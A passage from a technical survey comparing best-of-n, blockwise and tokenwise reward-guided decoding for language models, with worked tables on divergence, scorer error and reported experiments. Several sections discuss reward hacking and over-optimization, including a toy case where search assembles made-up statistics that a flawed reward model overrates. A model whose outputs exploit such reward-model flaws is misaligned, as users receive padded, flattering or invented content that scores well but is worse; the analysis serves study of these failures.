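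For normally distributed scores, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give the highest possible gain at a given divergence as √(2σ² × KL), where σ² is the variance of the response's score. Here that is 4√KL. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that the same expression is an upper limit for every method when the scores have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. No choice of unit can therefore beat it. Mroueh also proves that the formula log n − (n−1)/n is exact for continuous scores of this kind, so the looseness of the bound doesn't affect the comparison:

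| Procedure | Tokens generated | Divergence | Gain in score | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 on whole responses | 2,048 | 1.84 nats | 5.00 | 5.42 |
| Best-of-2 on each block | 256 | 1.55 nats | 4.51 | 4.97 |
| Best-of-16 on each block | 2,048 | 14.68 nats | 14.13 | 15.33 |
| Best-of-2,000,000 on whole responses | 256 million | 13.5 nats | 14.1 | 14.7 |

With an exact score, all four procedures achieve 91–96% of the highest possible gain for their divergence, so they lie close to a single curve of reward against the square root of the divergence. Best-of-2 on blocks falls near best-of-16 on whole responses on this curve, but generates an eighth of the text. Best-of-16 on blocks gains nearly three times as much as best-of-16 on whole responses, and whole-response selection would need about two million candidates to match that gain. The unit therefore changes the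 gain from a given number of candidates mainly by changing the divergence.

Experiments suggest that best-of-n on whole responses comes similarly close to the limit with real reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the limit for two tasks: summarizing Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model and replying safely to harmful prompts with a 7-billion-parameter model. Best-of-n stayed on or near the limit at every n they tried, but reaching the high end took almost 10,000 samples per prompt, which they consider impractical. Best-of-n can fall further short when there are few possible outputs. In an example by Verdun and colleagues with three, it stays visibly below the limit until n is about 50. In both cases the limit applies to the score being optimized, so being close to it doesn't show that quality has improved.

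### Adding errors that only unfinished text has

Now suppose the scorer judges finished responses exactly but makes an independent, normally distributed error on each candidate block. These errors can change which of the 16 candidates ranks highest. An error that affects all 16 equally, such as a misjudgment of the text they all continue, has no effect on the selection because only the ranking matters.

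For independent normal errors, Gao and colleagues derive the share of a gain in score that is real. It equals the variance of the true scores divided by the sum of the true variance and the error variance. The true variance of a block's score is 1 here, so an error variance of 3 makes only a quarter of the gain real. The second column below shows how often the scorer would rank the better of two random blocks first:

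| Error variance | Correct rankings | Real share of gain | True gain, best-of-2 on blocks | True gain, best-of-16 on blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 4.51 | 14.13 |
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 3.19 | 9.99 |
| 3 | 67% | 25% | 2.26 | 7.06 |
| 7 | 62% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 5.00 |

Best-of-16 on whole responses still has a true gain of 5.00, because it never scores unfinished text. Best-of-2 on blocks, the fair comparison at roughly equal divergence, has a much lower true gain once the error variance reaches 1. With equal numbers of candidates, blockwise selection has the higher true gain until the error variance reaches 7.

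A scorer that ranks blocks correctly only 62% of the time is plausible, since the ordinary reward models in Nikulkov's tests did no better than that on half-responses. The comparison is loose, because even a perfect scorer can't know how half a response will end, but it suggests that using a reward model not trained on unfinished text could eliminate the entire advantage of blockwise search.

If the final score contains the same errors as the block scores, with a variance of 1 in both, the true gain of best-of-16 on whole responses falls from 5.00 to 3.53, close to the 3.19 for best-of-2 on blocks. At equal divergence, errors in judging finished text reduce the gain from both methods about equally, and only errors specific to unfinished text put blockwise selection at a disadvantage.

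Averaging several scorers can reduce such errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if reward models have independent errors that average to zero, tilting toward their mean score approaches the result of tilting toward the exact score. In the illustration, averaging four scorers, each with an error variance of 3, would lower the variance to 0.75 and raise the true gain of best-of-16 on blocks from 7.06 to 10.7. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the scorers share, and scorers built from the same base model are likely to share some.

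The illustration treats block length as fixed, although shorter blocks are usually harder to judge. The smallest unit is therefore not always the best. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) reports that blocks of two tokens gave the highest rewards across a range of divergences, ahead of single tokens.

### Flaws assembled from pieces

The errors so far were small and spread over all the candidates, but a reward model can also badly overrate one kind of response. As a second invented example, suppose a reward model scores made-up statistics as if they were careful research, and gives its highest score to an eight-paragraph answer with a made-up statistic in every paragraph. The reference model includes a made-up statistic in each paragraph with probability 0.1, independently of the other paragraphs.

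The reference model puts a made-up statistic in all eight paragraphs once in 100 million responses, so best-of-16 on whole responses finds such a response about once in 6 million tries. With blockwise selection, at least one of 16 candidate paragraphs contains a made-up statistic 81% of the time. If such a paragraph always scores highest, all eight paragraphs contain one in 0.81^8, or about 19%, of the system's responses. Whole-response selection would need about 22 million samples to have the same chance.

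The length of the blocks has a dramatic effect. The next table divides the same flaw into different numbers of equally likely pieces, always with 16 candidates per choice:

| Pieces | Probability of each piece | Chance of returning the complete flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 6 million |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 390,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 8 | 1 in 10 | 19% |
| 16 | 1 in 3.2 | 96% |

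The chance of reaching the flaw rises steeply once a piece is likely to appear among the 16 candidates. With four pieces, each one is missing from all 16 candidates 85% of the time. With sixteen, that falls to 0.2%, so the system can nearly always take the next step toward the flaw.

The chance of finding this flaw differs between units even at similar divergence, unlike the average gain in the first illustration. Best-of-2 on the eight blocks has slightly lower divergence than best-of-16 on whole responses, but it returns the complete flaw ten times as often, or once in about 590,000 responses. Both chances are tiny.

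Under exact tilting, by contrast, a flaw has the same effect whether it is split into pieces or concentrated in one place. The analysis by Monteiro Paes and colleagues implies that an error in the score multiplies a response's weight by e^(error/β). With β = 1, eight errors of 0.5 raise the weight 55-fold, the same as a single error of 4. The advantage of small pieces therefore comes from choosing among only a few candidates.

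It also depends on every piece raising the score. Suppose the first seven made-up statistics have no effect on the score and the answer is overrated only once it has all eight. Blockwise selection then keeps each of the first seven with probability 0.1, the chance rate, and returns the complete flaw about once in 12 million responses. That is half as often as best-of-16 on whole responses. If one of the pieces lowers the score, a block that contains it is selected only when all 16 candidates contain it, which has a probability of 10^−16. A drop partway through doesn't affect whole-response selection, because it scores only the finished text.

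An accurate prefix scorer would give little guidance toward an all-or-nothing flaw like this. After the first piece, the reference model has a 1 in 10 million chance of supplying the other seven, so the expected final score rises by only a ten-millionth of the eventual overrating, far less than the ordinary differences between candidates. A scorer trained on sampled completions would probably have had no examples of the complete flaw. The signal becomes clear only near the end, when seven pieces are in place and the chance of completing the flaw is 1 in 10.

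Blockwise and tokenwise selection are therefore most prone to favoring features that wrongly raise the score at every step, such as flattery, padding, a confident tone or invented detail. They are almost as unlikely as best-of-n to produce a meaningless string that scores well only when complete, unless the scorer also overrates fragments of that string.

Stepwise selection will also rarely find a good response, such as a correct proof, if one of its essential steps is uncommon and scores low because it resembles a detour.

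## Controlled decoding: an experiment that varies the block size

In theory, the unit of selection makes no difference at equal divergence if the scores are exact, so any difference in practice should come mostly from errors in scoring unfinished text. Mudgal and colleagues compared the units directly in an early experiment. Their method, *controlled decoding* (CD), uses a trained prefix scorer either to guide single tokens or to choose among blocks, and they compared both uses with best-of-n on whole responses. They used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google language model, as the reference model and built the prefix scorer from it.

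### Two ways to train the prefix scorer

Mudgal and colleagues trained the prefix scorer in two ways. Both reduce the squared difference between the scorer's estimate and a target, but they use different targets for unfinished text.

*CD-FUDGE*, which adapts an older method called FUDGE, uses the final reward of the response as the target at every token. In the earlier example, the fragment "The reviews were very" is worth 0.66, but its target is always 0.9 or 0.1, so the scorer can learn the correct value only by averaging over many responses. The paper proves that this training signal is correct on average, provided the reference model wrote the responses.

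*CD-Q* builds its target from the scorer's own estimates one token later. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each possible next token by the estimated value of the text with that token added, then sums the results. The target equals the actual reward only at the end marker. If the next word is "good" with probability 0.7 and estimated value 0.9, or "harsh" with probability 0.3 and estimated value 0.1, the target is 0.66. This method removes the sampling noise and allows training on responses that another model wrote. However, an error in the estimate for a longer text carries over into the target for the shorter text before it. If the scorer wrongly values the text ending in "harsh" at 0.5, the target rises to 0.78.

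Either scorer works for both tokens and blocks without retraining, but the selection rule changes along with the unit. Tokenwise guidance makes higher-scoring tokens more likely, while blockwise selection always keeps the highest-scoring of K candidates. A difference in their results could therefore come from the selection rule as well as from the length of the text it applies to.

### Length as a reward without flaws

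The first experiment rewarded long replies to Reddit conversations. The reward was log(T/1024), where T is the number of tokens in the reply, so doubling the length added 0.69. The reward measured length exactly, so it had no flaws to exploit, and errors could come only from the prefix scorer.

In this experiment, blockwise selection with K = 6 and CD-Q as the scorer roughly matched best-of-50. Best-of-50 has a divergence of 2.93 nats, and each choice among six blocks adds at most 0.96 nats, so the match implies about three blocks per reply, or just under 100 tokens with 32-token blocks.

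Blockwise selection is well suited to producing long replies because length builds up block by block, like the additive rewards in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*. Suppose the reference model has a 50% chance of ending its reply in each block. Only one reply in 32 then continues past five blocks, and best-of-50 finds such a reply 80% of the time. Blockwise selection with K = 6 needs only one of the six candidates to continue at each block, and gets past five blocks 92% of the time. It reduces the amount of generated text by less than a factor of 50/6, because most of the 50 replies are short, while the six candidates continue for as long as the selected reply does.

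The quality of the scorer still mattered. CD-FUDGE predicted length less accurately than CD-Q, and in the paper's first version (2023) it did much worse in blockwise selection. Mudgal and colleagues suspect that its noisy predictions were the cause.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

The next experiment used a reward model trained on human judgments of which responses were more helpful and harmless. PaLM 2-L, a much larger model, evaluated the results by predicting which of two responses to a dialogue most people would prefer. No method used these predictions to select responses, so they could in principle reveal over-optimization.

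Tokenwise guidance improved little on the reference model. Blockwise selection gained much more, but neither method matched best-of-n at equal divergence.

This shortfall may come more from the scorers than from the units. Best-of-n used the reward model itself, which agreed with human preferences on 71% of test pairs. The prefix scorers agreed on only about 63%, even on complete responses. If scores and errors are normally distributed, these accuracies correspond to correlations with true quality of about 0.61 and 0.40. The quality gained from a given amount of selection is proportional to this correlation, so the prefix scorers would deliver about 65% of the reward model's gain even when choosing among whole responses. A fair test of the unit of selection would use the same scorer for both methods.

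Blockwise CD-Q did match best-of-n when Mudgal and colleagues applied the prefix scorer to a different base model without retraining the scorer. It also worked on models already trained by direct preference optimization. With those models, four candidates per block gave a win rate of about 70%, which took 32 candidates with the original reference model. These results suggest that a prefix scorer can still work after some change in the model that generates the continuation.

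The 2023 version of the paper contains two further results that bear more directly on reward-model flaws. In one, a small safety reward model guided token selection, and a larger one, not involved in the guidance, was used to score the replies. At the weakest reported setting, CD-Q raised the small model's average safety score by 7% but lowered the larger model's by 5%. At twice that strength, the small model's score did not change and the larger model's rose by 2%, so differences of this size may be mostly noise. At 20 times the weakest setting, the larger model's score fell by 27%. Mudgal and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to over-optimization. However, they do not report the small model's score at the highest setting, so a breakdown of the prefix scorer could also explain the fall.

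In the other experiment, when replies were selected only for safety, best-of-n roughly tripled their length, while blockwise selection left it nearly unchanged. The authors suspect that the reward model had learned a false link between length and safety. Blockwise selection would have less chance to exploit such a link, because its candidates are all 32 tokens long unless one ends the reply. It could still favor openings that tend to lead to long replies. Nobody checked whether the longer replies were worse, but whole-response selection plausibly exploited a flaw here that blockwise selection mostly did not.

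### Shrinking the block

Mudgal and colleagues also varied the block length, up to a maximum of 32 tokens. Shorter blocks gave lower win rates for a given divergence. Because the selection rule and scorer stayed the same, this comparison is cleaner than the one between blocks and tokens. Its weakness is that they took the divergence from the upper bound instead of measuring it.

For a 96-token reply, the bound in nats is:

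| Block length | Number of blocks | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens | 3 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 5.5 |
| 16 tokens | 6 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 11.0 |
| 8 tokens | 12 | 2.3 | 7.6 | 22.0 |
| 4 tokens | 24 | 4.6 | 15.3 | 44.0 |

The bound is loosest for short blocks, so it would make them look worse even if block length had no effect. This distortion grows with K. If a block has four equally likely versions, best-of-2 moves the output by 0.17 nats and the bound gives 0.19. With K = 16, the true figure can't exceed 1.39 nats, but the bound gives 1.84. Four-token continuations in open conversation usually have many more than four versions, so the distortion at small K is probably modest. Short blocks therefore probably do perform worse, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

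If the gap is real, the most likely cause is error in the prefix scorer. Adding four tokens changes a reply's expected reward less than adding 32 does, so a scoring error of the same size more often ranks the wrong candidate first.

The experiment is also limited in what it can show about over-optimization, because Mudgal and colleagues kept the divergence below 10 nats. In the table, 4-token blocks stay within that limit only with K = 2, whereas Gao and colleagues needed tens of thousands of whole responses to reach it. Blockwise selection can go well beyond 10 nats with an ordinary number of candidates, and its over-optimization would be most likely to appear there. The experiment also didn't include any length between 32 tokens and the full reply, so it can't show where an intermediate block might work best.

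### Sixteen-token blocks with two objectives

A later experiment used the same scorer for blocks and whole responses. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) selected for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a value function for each objective with the CD-FUDGE method, using Gemma-2-2B as the reference model. Their algorithm, RMOD, reweights the two objectives before each choice so that the weaker one counts for more, then keeps the candidate block with the highest weighted value. A simpler version always weights them equally.

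Responses could have up to 256 tokens, so selecting among 256-token blocks amounts to choosing among whole responses. The table gives the reward on the weaker objective, scored by the reward models behind the value functions. The divergences are upper bounds for RMOD, and those for equal weights are similar.

| Block length | K | Divergence, at most | Reward, RMOD | Reward, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
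| 16 tokens | 2 | 2.9 nats | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 16 tokens | 4 | 9.4 nats | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 16 tokens | 16 | 27.7 nats | 1.27 | 1.12 |
| 256 tokens | 4 | 1.0 nats | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 256 tokens | 16 | 3.0 nats | 0.80 | 0.71 |

Choosing among four candidates for each 16-token block gave a reward of 0.95, compared with 0.80 for choosing among 16 whole responses. Son and colleagues conclude that blockwise selection is better in both performance and compute. But blockwise selection also had about three times the divergence. With only two candidates per block, its divergence was nearly equal to that of choosing among 16 whole responses, and its reward was lower, at 0.68 compared with 0.80.

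Looseness in the bound probably doesn't explain this reversal. The 3.0 nats for whole responses seems to be based on about 1.6 blocks per reply, but a reply of at most 256 tokens should fit in one block, which gives a bound of 1.84 nats. Even if every 16-token block had only two equally likely versions, best-of-2 on about 15 blocks would produce a divergence of 1.94 nats. Short blocks therefore seem to produce at least as much divergence for a smaller gain, which agrees with Mudgal and colleagues' block-size result.

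None of these rewards can show whether blockwise selection over-optimizes. If a reward model overrates made-up statistics, a stronger search finds more replies that contain them, and the reward rises as it would for real improvements. Scoring finished replies with the original reward models exposes errors in the value functions, because a block that a value function rated highly may lead to a low-scoring reply. But it can't expose errors in the reward models themselves.

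Son and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to score the helpfulness and harmlessness of replies to 1,024 prompts. A reply won if its lower score beat the lower score of the reference model's reply. With 16 candidates throughout, the win rates were:

| Selection rule | 16-token blocks | Whole responses |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 57.6% | 57.0% |
| Priority to the weaker objective | 59.1% | 52.6% |
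| Helpfulness only | – | 58.5% |

With equal weights, blocks and whole responses did about equally well, given that each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Yet in the previous table, the reward at the same weights was 1.12 for 16-token blocks and 0.71 for whole responses. Much of the blocks' extra reward may therefore not reflect better quality. The two comparisons don't match exactly, because GPT-4o's test used the reward models rather than the value functions to choose among whole responses.

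Selecting by block does clearly better than selecting whole responses when the weaker objective gets priority, but the two methods apply that priority differently. RMOD adjusts its weights block by block, while the whole-response method picks the response whose lower reward is highest. Whole-response selection for helpfulness alone scored within a point of RMOD.

Whole-response selection showed slight signs of over-optimization. When it selected for harmlessness alone, the win rate fell from 52.7% at K = 4 to 51.1% at K = 16. Son and colleagues attribute the fall to over-optimization of the harmlessness reward model, although it is about one standard error. For blockwise selection, they report the win rate as judged by GPT-4o only at K = 16, so it could have peaked at a smaller K.

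They also varied the block length on a second set of prompts, with five objectives and 16 candidates. Of the lengths tested (4, 8, 16, 32 and 128 tokens), 16 and 32 raised the reward on the weakest objective the most. Shorter blocks earned less reward even though they allowed more choices, which suggests that the value functions struggled to judge small additions. Two-token blocks did best in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, so the best length probably depends on the scorer. That paper still used four-token blocks for dialogue because they performed about as well as tokenwise guidance, which was 2.7 to 4.4 times slower.

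### Block length and independent measures of quality

Blockwise selection can also beat whole-response selection under an independent judge when both use the same compute. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) compared a form of blockwise selection with best-of-30 on eight language models and four tasks, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. The tasks covered harmlessness, positive film reviews and school mathematics. Blockwise selection had the higher win rate against the unmodified model in 31 of the 32 comparisons. On the first harmlessness task, its win rate averaged 77%, compared with 70% for best-of-30.

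They kept the block length fixed but varied the number of candidates along the response. Drawing more candidates for early blocks worked better than drawing the same number for every block, which in turn worked better than drawing more for later blocks. In one illustration, an even schedule draws three candidates for each of four blocks, and an early-weighted schedule draws 6, 3, 2 and 1. Both draw 12 candidates, but the bound on divergence is 1.73 nats for the even schedule and 1.58 for the early-weighted one. Where the candidates are drawn can therefore matter as much as how many are drawn. Quamar and colleagues did not match blockwise selection and best-of-30 by divergence, so blockwise selection may have won simply because it applied stronger selection.

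Mathematics problems have correct answers, which provide a measure independent of the reward model. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) varied how often a process reward model was used to select among partial solutions. The method keeps several partial solutions. After each selection, the survivors continue for a set number of steps without further selection, then branch into several candidates for the next step. The method is ordinary beam search if it selects at every step and best-of-n if it selects only at the end.

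With a strong mathematics model, selecting at every third step instead of every step raised the best accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by about 4 points. Selecting at every third step reached 88% with about a quarter of the compute that selecting at every step needed to reach 87.5%. A weaker general-purpose model did best with selection at every step. Chen and colleagues suggest that frequent checks can add noise by scoring fragments of reasoning, and that weak models need more guidance.

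The effect of difficulty was inconsistent. Within MATH-500, more frequent selection worked better on harder problems, but less frequent selection often worked better on the AIME competition problems, which are harder still. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of block length, because the candidates differ by only one step at each selection, however long the interval between selections.

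The results show little sign of over-optimization as the number of candidates grows. Between 64 and 256 candidates, best-of-n accuracy fell from 87.6% to 87.2%, a difference of two problems out of 500. Beam search rose from 87.0% to 89.3% at 128 candidates, then fell to 88.8%. When Chen and colleagues used separate problems to choose the selection interval that maximized accuracy, accuracy stayed at 90.1% and then rose to 90.4%.

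The clearest trade-off between reward and quality comes from images. Singh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *CoDe*, applied blockwise selection to Stable Diffusion, which turns random noise into a picture over hundreds of steps. Their blocks are runs of these steps. In one test, the reward favored images that compress into small files, which has nothing to do with whether they match the prompt. All values below are relative to the unmodified model:

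| Unit of selection | Reward | Distance from ordinary images | Match with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 1.23 | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| Block of steps | 1.65 | 2.12 | 0.95 |
| Single step | 1.83 | 2.86 | 0.88 |

Selecting by smaller units gave higher reward but produced images that matched the prompt less well. The table doesn't hold divergence fixed, so the effect of the unit can't be separated from that of stronger selection. In a related test that started from a reference image, selecting by block gave almost as much reward as selecting by single step, with less than half the divergence.

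Singh and colleagues also ran a toy version with points on a plane instead of images. Selecting at every step made the outputs collapse to nearly a single point. The reward was exact, so small units can destroy variety on their own. Blocks with 2 to 10 candidates each performed like best-of-n with 30 to 500 candidates, at about the same divergence.

Unlike a reward model scoring half a sentence, the reward function for images scores an estimate of the whole output, even with single-step selection. At each selection, the system predicts the finished picture and gives that prediction to the reward function.

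## Scoring every token with a reward model built for finished responses

Text generation has no low-compute equivalent of the previews used in the image experiments, so the simplest tokenwise methods run the reward model on the unfinished text and use its score as is. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) did this with an ordinary reward model trained only on finished responses.

### How the score changes the next token

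At each position, ARGS (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search) takes the k tokens with the highest probability under the reference model. It adds each one to the text so far, scores the k resulting texts with the reward model, and computes a total for each token:

log-probability of the token + w × reward of the text with the token added.

The greedy version keeps the token with the highest total at each position. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (RAD; Deng and Raffel, 2023) uses nearly the same rule but samples the token. RAD is the tokenwise guidance described earlier, restricted to the top k tokens, with strength β.

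Suppose the text so far is "The reviews were", there are three candidates, and w and β are both 1.5:

| Next token | Probability | Reward | ARGS total | Probability under RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.39 | 30.6% |
| good | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.45 | 28.8% |
| glowing | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.11 | 40.6% |

Greedy decoding picks "mixed" both without guidance and at w = 1. At w = 1.5, ARGS picks "glowing". Suppose the score of 1.0 for "glowing" is a mistake and the right score is 0.4. Its total would then be −1.01, the lowest of the three. An error of 0.6 in scoring a four-word fragment decides the greedy choice and raises the chance of "glowing" under RAD from 22% to 41%. If "glowing" is picked, the rest of the response has to continue from it.

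RAD limits the damage by keeping rewards between 0 and 1, so with β = 1.5 it can change the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most 4.5. ARGS doesn't bound its reward, so at w = 1.5 a reward gap of 5 points outweighs an 1,800-fold difference in probability.

The two methods also use differently trained reward models. Deng and Raffel fine-tuned a small model on human-rated text to predict the rating of the whole text from every prefix, with more weight on longer prefixes. This makes it partly a prefix scorer, similar to the one in CD-FUDGE. They used it to steer GPT-2 Large away from toxic continuations of up to 20 tokens, and measured toxicity with a separate classifier. RAD had the lowest average maximum toxicity of all the methods they compared, including some that retrain the language model. Toxicity is probably an easy case for tokenwise scoring, because a single word often determines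 whether a text is toxic.

Khanov and colleagues tried the harder task of making replies more helpful and harmless. Their reward model picked the preferred response in 75% of held-out pairs. With a reward weight of 1.5 and 10 candidate tokens per step, their method, ARGS, raised the average reward of finished responses by 19.6% over greedy decoding, measured by the same reward model that guided it. GPT-4 rated the ARGS response at least as good as the greedy one on 64% of 300 prompts. ARGS is still a common baseline, and Lin and Zhang ran it in 2026 with 25 candidates and a weight of 0.5 or 1.

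### Why a fragment's score can be arbitrary

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained only on finished responses may give any score to an unfinished one. They write a text's score as a running sum with one contribution per token. Training compares only the totals of finished responses, so it does not determine the individual contributions. A four-token response with a total of 1 might have contributions of 0, 0, 0 and 1, or of 5, −3, −2 and 1.

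Two reward models that differ only in this way have the same training loss and accuracy on test pairs, and they pick the same winner in every best-of-n selection. But in tokenwise guidance, the first has no effect until the last token, while the second strongly favors the opening token for no good reason.

The theorem describes what training permits, and a trained network may behave very differently. Best-of-n also depends on the reward model generalizing well, because training doesn't directly fix the score of a new finished response either. But a new finished response looks much like the training examples, while a fragment stops at a point where few of those examples end.

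Rashid and colleagues checked this on 40 pairs of summaries, which they cut to 25%, 50% or 75% of their length or left whole. Two people chose the more promising summary in each pair. The reward model's choices matched theirs 50%, 43% and 50% of the time at the three shortened lengths and 80% of the time on whole summaries. About ten pairs per length is weak evidence by itself, but the result matches Nikulkov's larger tests on half-responses.

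### Training on partial responses

Rashid and colleagues propose training the reward model on fragments too. They cut both responses in a preference pair to the same length and train the reward model to score the opening of the preferred response higher. They repeat this for many lengths. With unlimited data, the difference between two fragments' scores determines the probability that a response with the first opening was preferred to a response with the second. They call the resulting method PARGS.

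They compared it with ARGS and best-of-10 on three tasks, using a separate reward model for finished responses to measure the results. The last two columns give the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred PARGS or its rival, leaving out ties:

| Task | Reward: ARGS | Reward: PARGS | Reward: best-of-10 | PARGS vs. ARGS | PARGS vs. best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 1.57 | 2.36 | 2.20 | 73–27 | 55–45 |
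| Dialogue | −0.97 | −0.88 | 0.17 | 49–40 | 36–53 |
| Varied instructions | 0.01 | 0.21 | 1.15 | 42–35 | 29–52 |

Training on fragments clearly helped with summaries. In dialogue, its reward advantage over ARGS was well within the margin of error, and best-of-10 beat it both there and on the remaining task, though with far more compute. In dialogue, where the reward model was about 20 times smaller than the language model, PARGS added 47% to the compute needed to generate one response, while best-of-10 added about 900%. With the same compute as PARGS, best-of-n could not have generated even two samples.

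The remedy has two weaknesses that more data would not fix. First, it assumes that the better response also had the better opening, which is often false. Second, Rashid and colleagues prove that even with a perfectly trained scorer, PARGS doesn't sample from the tilted distribution over finished responses. Each step corresponds to a ratio of two different tilted distributions, one over texts of the current length and one over texts a token shorter. Exact sampling needs the look-ahead factor described earlier, which averages over a number of completions that grows exponentially with length.

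### Scoring a fragment by its best completion

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how the mistaken assumption about openings can mislead PARGS. Opening A leads to the best response and to two bad ones, and opening B leads to a mediocre one. In the three training comparisons, the best response beats the mediocre one, and the mediocre one beats each of the bad ones. Responses that start with A win only one of these comparisons, so PARGS scores A below B.

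Controlled decoding uses value functions, which can lead to the same mistake. If A leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability and B always leads to 4, the expected rewards are 0 and 4, so B again looks better.

Their alternative, FaRMA, scores a fragment by the best response that could follow from it, which gives 6 for A and 4 for B. Searching all completions would be impossible, so they train the model so that the score at each position equals the highest score available one token later. They alternate this with ordinary training on pairs of finished responses. FaRMA also scores every possible next token in one pass. On 100 summaries it took 5 minutes, compared with about 30 for ARGS and PARGS. Its average reward was 2.05, compared with 1.46 for ARGS and 1.56 for PARGS.

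Rashid and colleagues argue that a fragment's score should not depend on the reference model, since that is the model they want to improve. But the tilted distribution does depend on the reference model. In the example with rewards of 6, −6 and 4, the exact look-ahead factors at β = 1 are about 202 for A and 55 for B, so it is correct to score A higher. If only one in a million continuations of A earned 6 and the rest earned −6, A's look-ahead factor would fall to about 0.003, far below B's, but FaRMA's ideal score for A would still be 6.

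If that 6 is an error in the reward model, scoring by the best completion steers the text toward it from the first token, which removes the protection an accurate value function gives against rare, all-or-nothing flaws. Training toward a maximum also tends to inflate scores. Among 100,000 tokens with independent scoring errors, the largest error is on average 4.4 standard deviations above zero, and part of that error carries over to the score one token earlier.

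A trained scorer will miss some such completions, so it is less dangerous in practice than the ideal score. But the rule is still safe only to the extent that the reward model's highest scores are reliable.

### Reward hacking and degenerate text

In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to ARGS as the guidance gets stronger. They generated responses to 1,000 prompts using the language model Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding and guidance weights of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, then had GPT-4 compare 300 of the responses with unguided ones. They saw no reward hacking at a weight of 0.5. At higher weights, the average reward kept rising, but GPT-4 preferred the unguided response more than 60% of the time.

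Wang and colleagues distinguish this from *over-steering*, in which very strong guidance pushes the text so far from the reference model that it degenerates and its reward falls too. Khanov and colleagues had seen this pattern in ARGS: as they raised w, the average reward rose to a peak and then declined, and at large weights the responses became less relevant to the prompt. They suspected that a high weight favors short-term reward over the coherence of the whole response. Training the reward model on fragments doesn't prevent over-steering. In one test of PARGS on summaries with ten candidates per token, raising the weight from 2 to 2.5 cut the average reward from 3.88 to 2.65.

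When the reward of the finished response falls, the fragment scores have led to text that even the guiding reward model scores poorly. When the reward rises but quality falls, the reward model is overrating finished responses. Best-of-n can exploit this second error too, if the reference model writes such responses often enough. Wang and colleagues did not run best-of-n alongside ARGS, so their experiment can't show whether tokenwise selection exploits the error sooner.

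They then capped the reward at each token, so any score above the cap counted as the cap. A cap of 5 reduced the hacking, and a cap of 2 prevented it at every weight they tried. Both caps lowered the average reward but gave better GPT-4 results than uncapped ARGS at the higher weights.

Part of the explanation may be that a cap of 2 switches off the guidance for much of the text. When several candidates score above 2, the cap makes their rewards equal, so the choice depends on the reference model's probabilities. This could be common, because unguided responses had an average reward of 2.76 in the paper's main test with the same language model and dataset. But fragments may score lower than finished responses, so it is unclear how often this happens.

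Wang and colleagues also prove that keeping rewards between 0 and B limits divergence from the reference model to an amount proportional to B times the weight. The caps in the experiment set no lower limit on rewards, so the proof doesn't fully cover them. A very low score for one candidate could still outweigh a large difference in probability.

A cap also gives good and excellent candidates the same reward. In another test, capping lowered the average reward of controlled decoding from 3.10 to 2.96 but barely changed that of ARGS (3.26 without a cap, 3.29 with one). Wang and colleagues prefer an S-shaped curve, which gives nearly the maximum reward to candidates above a threshold and nearly zero to those below it. In four settings, GPT-4 rated ARGS with this curve at least as good as ordinary ARGS on 59 to 75% of prompts. But the researchers chose a weight for each setting that was too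 low to cause hacking, so these comparisons don't show how well the curve resists it.

### Placing boundaries where the language model is uncertain

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, keep the ordinary reward model but use it only at points where a segment of text seems complete. Their method, CARDS, finds these points from the entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of how uncertain the next token is. The first token of a new phrase is usually harder to predict than the tokens within a phrase. With LLaMA-7B, a segment ends when the entropy reaches 3 nats, the uncertainty of a choice among about 20 equally likely tokens.

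CARDS samples one segment at a time and scores the whole text up to the end of that segment. If the score reaches a target, CARDS accepts the segment. If not, it accepts the segment with probability e^((score − target)/β) and otherwise samples another. With β = 0.7, a score 0.5 points below the target gives the segment a 49% chance of acceptance, and a score 2 points below gives it a 6% chance. The target rises as the response gets longer.

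For a 128-token response from LLaMA-7B, ARGS with 40 candidates per token needed 5,120 reward-model calls, while CARDS needed about 39. CARDS generated more text but took about a third of the time. GPT-4 rated the CARDS responses 6.28 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.82 for ARGS.

Li and colleagues claim that ordinary reward models remain accurate on these segments and approximate the value function there. In their tests, the models were nearly as accurate on segments as on full responses, and segment scores correlated strongly with final scores. However, these tests used ordinary responses, while CARDS repeatedly selects for high scores, where errors are more common.

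Their results from processing four prompts at once also support the idea that boundaries matter. They placed shared boundaries using the average uncertainty across the batch, which fits each response less well. The average reward fell from 12.17 to 9.74, and GPT-4's rating fell slightly, from 7.66 to 7.48.

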